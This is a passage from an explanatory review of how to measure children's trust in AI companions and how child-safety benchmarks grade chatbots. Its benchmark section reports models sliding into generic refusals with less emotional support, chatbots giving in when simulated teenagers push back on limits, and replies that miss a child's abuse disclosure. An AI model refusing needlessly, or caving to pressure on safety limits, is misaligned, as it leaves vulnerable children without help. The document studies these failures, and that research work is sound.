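The measure also requires many false answers. With only 20, B's true rate of accepting falsehoods could plausibly be from about 15% to 52%, and a ten-minute session fits fewer than 20. The measure is therefore better suited to comparing groups than to grading one child.

### Asking children whether they trust AI

Ragone and colleagues developed the K-AI Trust questionnaire with pupils aged 9 to 11 at a primary school in Italy. They began by rewording an adult scale of general tendency to trust technology, and 289 children rated its six statements. They dropped one statement because its ratings were too weakly related to the rest. The children's ratings of the other five were only modestly consistent with one another.

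They then drew on children's rights principles and consulted teachers to write new questions on topics such as safety, usefulness and personal data. In the second study, 85 of the children each asked ChatGPT at least two maths questions aloud before answering the researchers' questions. ChatGPT sometimes got the sums wrong, partly because of background noise, and its mistakes surprised, amused or confused the children. In a third study, 85 children from the original group answered a revised set of nine questions, again after using an AI system.

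The researchers used *confirmatory factor analysis* to check whether a single underlying attitude could explain the pattern of answers. The single-factor model fitted poorly. Its CFI, a standard index of fit, was 0.84, when researchers usually want at least 0.90, and its RMSEA, another index, was 0.13, when they usually want less than about 0.08. A model that divided the questions into two groups, on usefulness and transparency, fitted no better, so Ragone and colleagues kept the single factor because it was simpler. That is reasonable for a first version, but with 85 children it is weak evidence that trust in AI is a single attitude at this age. Answers to one question, on whether systems should ask permission before using personal data, had almost no connection with the rest, possibly because a child can want to be asked for permission whether or not she trusts the system.

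Children's average score was 3.03 out of 5, and across the three studies Ragone and colleagues describe most children as "cautious and balanced". The scores can't show this, because the middle option on every question was a version of "I don't know", and a child who chose it every time would score exactly 3. The researchers also didn't compare the scores with how often the AI was right.

The questionnaire is also meant to measure trust in a system the child has just used, but its questions are about "smart systems" or "intelligent systems" in general, with Alexa, TikTok and ChatGPT as examples. A, B and C could all agree that such systems make mistakes and answer every other question the same way. The studies did not test whether children with high scores believed more false answers or checked fewer of them. Ragone and colleagues acknowledge that children may give the answers they think adults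 want, and suggest adding trust games or observation.

Even a direct question about a particular claim can mislead. In *The Quest for Truth*, children tested a surprising claim for themselves and knew that the experimenter was wrong, yet between 29% and 43% of them still endorsed it, depending on who the experimenter was. Conversely, young people who correctly identify an error may not act on that knowledge. *Trust issues*, a study of how adolescents judge online sources, found that when the errors were ones of meaning, those who could identify the inaccurate webpage still did not choose the accurate one more often than chance. A good test therefore has to record children's behavior as well as their answers.

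### A card game with planned mistakes

A test could combine the control of the laboratory tasks with a real product. Suppose an eight-year-old plays a card game with an AI companion. Each card has a flap covering a picture of animals or vehicles, and the companion says how many there are. The companion uses the product's normal voice and app, but the researchers script its answers.

For each card, the child first says whether she believes the companion. She may then lift the flap to check, or ask a nearby adult for help, before giving a final answer. She earns three counters for a correct final answer and loses one for lifting the flap. A child who wants counters should therefore accept the answer of a companion that is right 90% of the time, because she will average 2.7 counters per card without checking and 2 if she checks. If the companion is right only half the time, she should lift the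 flap. The game records belief, checking and help-seeking separately, much as Orticio and colleagues counted how many cartoon aliens children inspected before accepting a claim. The researcher opens every flap at the end of the turn, so the child sees the companion's record whatever she chose.

The companion establishes that record over the first 20 cards, getting nine of ten animals and nine of ten vehicles right. In the next 20, it still gets nine of ten animals right but only five of ten vehicles. The added errors are all on vehicles, which gives the child a pattern to discover. If she keeps believing the companion about animals but stops believing it about vehicles, she will accept 9 of the 14 true answers in this round and 1 of the 6 false ones, for a discrimination of 0.48. A child who becomes equally doubtful about both will score about 0.

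The researchers then randomly assign children to four groups. For two groups, the companion's accuracy on vehicles returns to nine in ten, and for the other two it stays at five in ten. In one group of each pair, the companion also says, "Sorry, I got some of the vehicles wrong." A fifth group plays the whole game with an accurate companion, to show how much trust changes through boredom or practice. All the children return a week later.

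At each stage, the child divides ten counters between two bowls to predict how many of the next ten vehicle cards the companion will get right. Unlike a trust score, her prediction can be compared directly with the companion's accuracy. The table shows sensible predictions for a child who suspects the companion may have changed and so applies the rule of succession to only the last ten vehicle cards.

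| When she predicts | Companion that improves | Companion that only apologises |
|---|---|---|
| After the first ten vehicle cards (nine right) | 8 | 8 |
| After the next ten (five right) | 5 | 5 |
| Just after the apology, if there is one | 5 | 5 |
| After ten more (nine right or five right) | 8 | 5 |
| A week later, before any new cards | 8 | 5 |

A well-calibrated trust curve falls as the companion makes errors and rises again as correct answers accumulate. It should stay low if the companion has apologised but not improved. A jump in trust right after the apology would be a warning sign, because the child has seen no new answers.

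The exact heights of the two columns matter less than the gap between them. A cautious child who weights all 30 vehicle cards equally would end up predicting 7 or 8 for the improved companion and 6 for the other, which is also sensible. A prediction that stays at 5 after the companion has improved shows undertrust, and one that never falls from 8 shows overtrust. Predictions for the animal cards should hardly change in either case.

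To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 70% of children believing the next vehicle claim, the study would need about 93 children in each of its five groups, or 465 in all. Asking children repeatedly what they believe could make them more careful than they are at home, so researchers should ask some of them only at the end. The game would suit children aged about seven to twelve, but adolescents would need harder material. A separate version would have to test promises. For instance, the companion could promise to save a child's favourite card for last and then fail to do so.

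Scripted answers show how children respond to a given pattern of right and wrong answers, but not how the product performs without a script. Testers would therefore also have to ask the unscripted companion several hundred questions typical of children, and note how often it is right, how sure it sounds and whether it corrects its errors.

### What child-safety benchmarks score

Existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts or scenarios with rules for grading a model's replies, cover part of this second task. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) tested whether six models refused unsafe or unsuitable requests from children. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2025) distinguished children aged 7 to 12 from teenagers. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) added emotional and social risks and tested 47 models.

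Refusal is a poor measure of safety when a child needs help. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people. The paper criticises evaluations that assume refusing is the right response.

Newer benchmarks measure more than whether a model refuses. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 500 prompts and found failure rates from 2% to 58%, though eight of its twelve risk areas concern people using AI to harm children, not children using it themselves. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) simulated children in four age groups. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) introduced the KIDBench benchmark, and *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues,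 2026) tested 18 chatbots on adolescents' mental health problems. KORA, a public benchmark from a group of the same name, covers the widest range of everyday risks.

| Benchmark | Ages simulated | Exchanges per conversation | What graders score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | Minors | 1 | Whether the reply recognises a risk and refuses, calms or redirects |
| KORA | 7–17 | Usually 3 | Safety, plus seven habits such as flattery and expressed doubt |
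| Murali and colleagues | 6–17 | 5 | Nine qualities, including privacy and emotional safety |
| Arif and colleagues | 7–11 | 5 | Qualities such as fit to the child's age, support and boundaries |
| Mock and colleagues | 13–17 | Up to 20 | 22 safety criteria developed with clinicians |

None of these covers long use. A teenager who sends a companion 50 messages a night would pass the longest of these conversations on the first evening. But length matters even in short conversations. In KIDBench, many models' replies got worse over five exchanges, mainly because the models gave more generic refusals and less emotional support, not because they produced more harmful content. *CompanionSafe* (2026) offers a useful design for studying this in AI companions, with 1,300 separate dialogues at each of four lengths, from one turn to seven.

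A chatbot's safety also depends on what the child says. Mock and colleagues copied each conversation at a chosen point and continued the copies with different replies from a simulated teenager. When the teenager pushed back against a limit the chatbot had set, failure rates on mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by about 10 to 12 percentage points. Overall, chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria, or 24.9% when given a prompt identifying the user as a teenager and explaining how to respond safely. A chatbot counted as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario, so these percentages are not shares of bad conversations. Even with the prompt, the failure rate for responding to indirect signs of suicide risk was 52%.

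KORA is the one that grades expressed doubt separately. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that differences in how often models admitted uncertainty or encouraged checking accounted for 31% of the variation in their overall safety scores. But a model that hedged at random would also admit uncertainty often, so graders would have to compare a model's doubts with its actual errors to measure whether its confidence is calibrated.

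How often a model referred children to a trusted adult accounted for 77% of the variation in safety scores. This is partly because KORA counts failing to refer a child to a professional or other adult as mishandling a mental health problem, so referral itself improves the score. Referral can also be unsafe. Arif and colleagues examined 65 replies to children who might be at risk from a parent or relative, and about a quarter recommended turning to a parent or family member without any caveat.

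None of these benchmarks grades what a system does after its own mistake. KORA covers false information and grades whether a model gives in to pressure from a child, but not whether the model later corrects itself. In Mock and colleagues' scenarios, the pushback comes after the chatbot has rightly set a limit. Their method of copying conversations could easily fill this gap. Testers could insert a false answer about spiders into a conversation and continue it in three ways, with the child pointing out the mistake, objecting to a different answer that was true, or saying nothing. They could then grade whether the companion admits the error, holds firm when it is right, and corrects itself without being asked.

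Another gap is how a companion responds when a child discloses harm. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) examined 17 sets of safety categories, including several of these benchmarks. Of the 144 categories clear enough to classify, 104 described the model's output, 25 the user's intentions and 15 the user's condition or the effect on the user. None covered a child revealing that another person was hurting her. Egal and Taskin also sent five invented disclosures to six chatbots. All six recognised the danger when a child reported the abuse of a friend, but none of the 30 replies asked the kind of open follow-up question that child interview specialists recommend. A companion could therefore do well on these benchmarks and still ignore a child who confides in it.

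A model's score also doesn't show whether a product built on it is safe. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports that 47% of 1,144 conversations failed in tests of 11 apps with their ordinary settings. The testers also audited features such as sign-up and parental controls, which often looked safer than the conversations. Common Sense Media also tests whole products, using questions like those young people ask.

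### Simulated children and real ones

Simulation lets researchers test dangerous situations without putting a child in them. They can also compare very large numbers of conversations, such as the 32,555 in Mock and colleagues' study, and change one reply while keeping everything else the same.

Whether the simulated children talk like real ones is much less certain. Murali and colleagues matched theirs to recorded children's speech on features such as sentence length, but state that they aimed for plausibility, not a replica. Models scored lower with simulated six- to eight-year-olds (0.715 out of 1) than with nine- to eleven-year-olds (0.797). The gap may reflect a real weakness with younger children, but the researchers had made the youngest group's messages shorter and more random, and real six-year-olds may be difficult in other ways. In KIDBench, human raters judged 70% of a sample of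 simulated messages clearly childlike, 26% slightly off and 4% not childlike. Clinicians rated the simulated teenagers in SAFE-Teen as mostly or very realistic, but no adolescents checked them.

Real conversations would help correct these simulations. Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymised usage data with independent researchers. This data could show how children phrase their questions and when they show distress. Children's conversations can identify them even without a name, so researchers would need strict limits on who could read the data.

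Simulated children are suited to measuring a companion's trustworthiness, such as whether it gives false answers or promises secrecy it can't provide. However realistic they become, they can't replace real children in studies of trust, like the card game. If a simulated child is scripted to forgive the companion after an apology, its forgiveness isn't evidence that a seven-year-old would do the same.

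### Misleading children in a study

The card game involves deception because the researchers plan the companion's mistakes without telling the child. Parents should know about the mistakes before they consent. The child should also give her own agreement, called assent, as the pupils in the K-AI studies did. The researcher can tell her beforehand that the companion sometimes gets things wrong, that she may stop at any time and that she will get the same prize however she plays. The warning about mistakes may make her more careful, but every group will hear it. Because children find it hard to refuse an adult, the researcher should also stop if a child goes quiet or keeps looking at the door.

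Afterwards, the researchers have to *debrief* her by explaining what they hid and why. If they do this after the first session, they can't use the measurements taken a week later. If they wait, she spends a week without knowing that the mistakes were planned. The game limits the harm of waiting, because she has seen under every flap and takes home no false belief about the pictures. She doesn't take the companion home either. A companion that taught her false facts about spiders would be worse, because she might repeat them at school before the researchers could correct her. The companion should also be a character she has never met, so the study doesn't damage an existing attachment.

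At the end, the researcher should tell the child that the mistakes were deliberate and that she wasn't silly to believe them, then ask her to explain this back. The researcher should also tell her that the game doesn't show how reliable her own devices are. If a family doesn't return for the second session, the researchers still owe them this explanation.

Some people will object that a child can't agree to a deception she doesn't know about, even if her parents have consented. Researchers can avoid this problem by telling children that the companion will make mistakes and asking them to find them. This would test checking skills well, but it would reveal less about ordinary trust because the children would be looking for errors. The deception is easier to defend when a study without it can't answer the research question and the worst likely result is that a child loses a few counters.

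Researchers must never show children harmful content, such as sexual material, encouragement of self-harm or cruel replies to real distress, to see how their trust changes. The exposure itself would harm the child, a parent's consent would not make it acceptable, and a debriefing might not undo the harm. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues told the adult researchers what categories of content to expect and let them opt out at any time. A child can't meaningfully make that choice, because she would have to understand the material before deciding whether to see it.

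This rule also affects harmless studies. A companion that composes its own replies could say something harmful by accident, so in a study with children it should use scripted answers, or an adult should approve each reply before the child receives it.

Researchers can study how harmful content affects trust by interviewing adolescents who have already encountered it, without making them reread the conversation. Before asking any questions, the researcher should tell each participant which disclosures must be reported and to whom. Otherwise, the researcher could break the confidence of a teenager whose AI companion has already disclosed something private.
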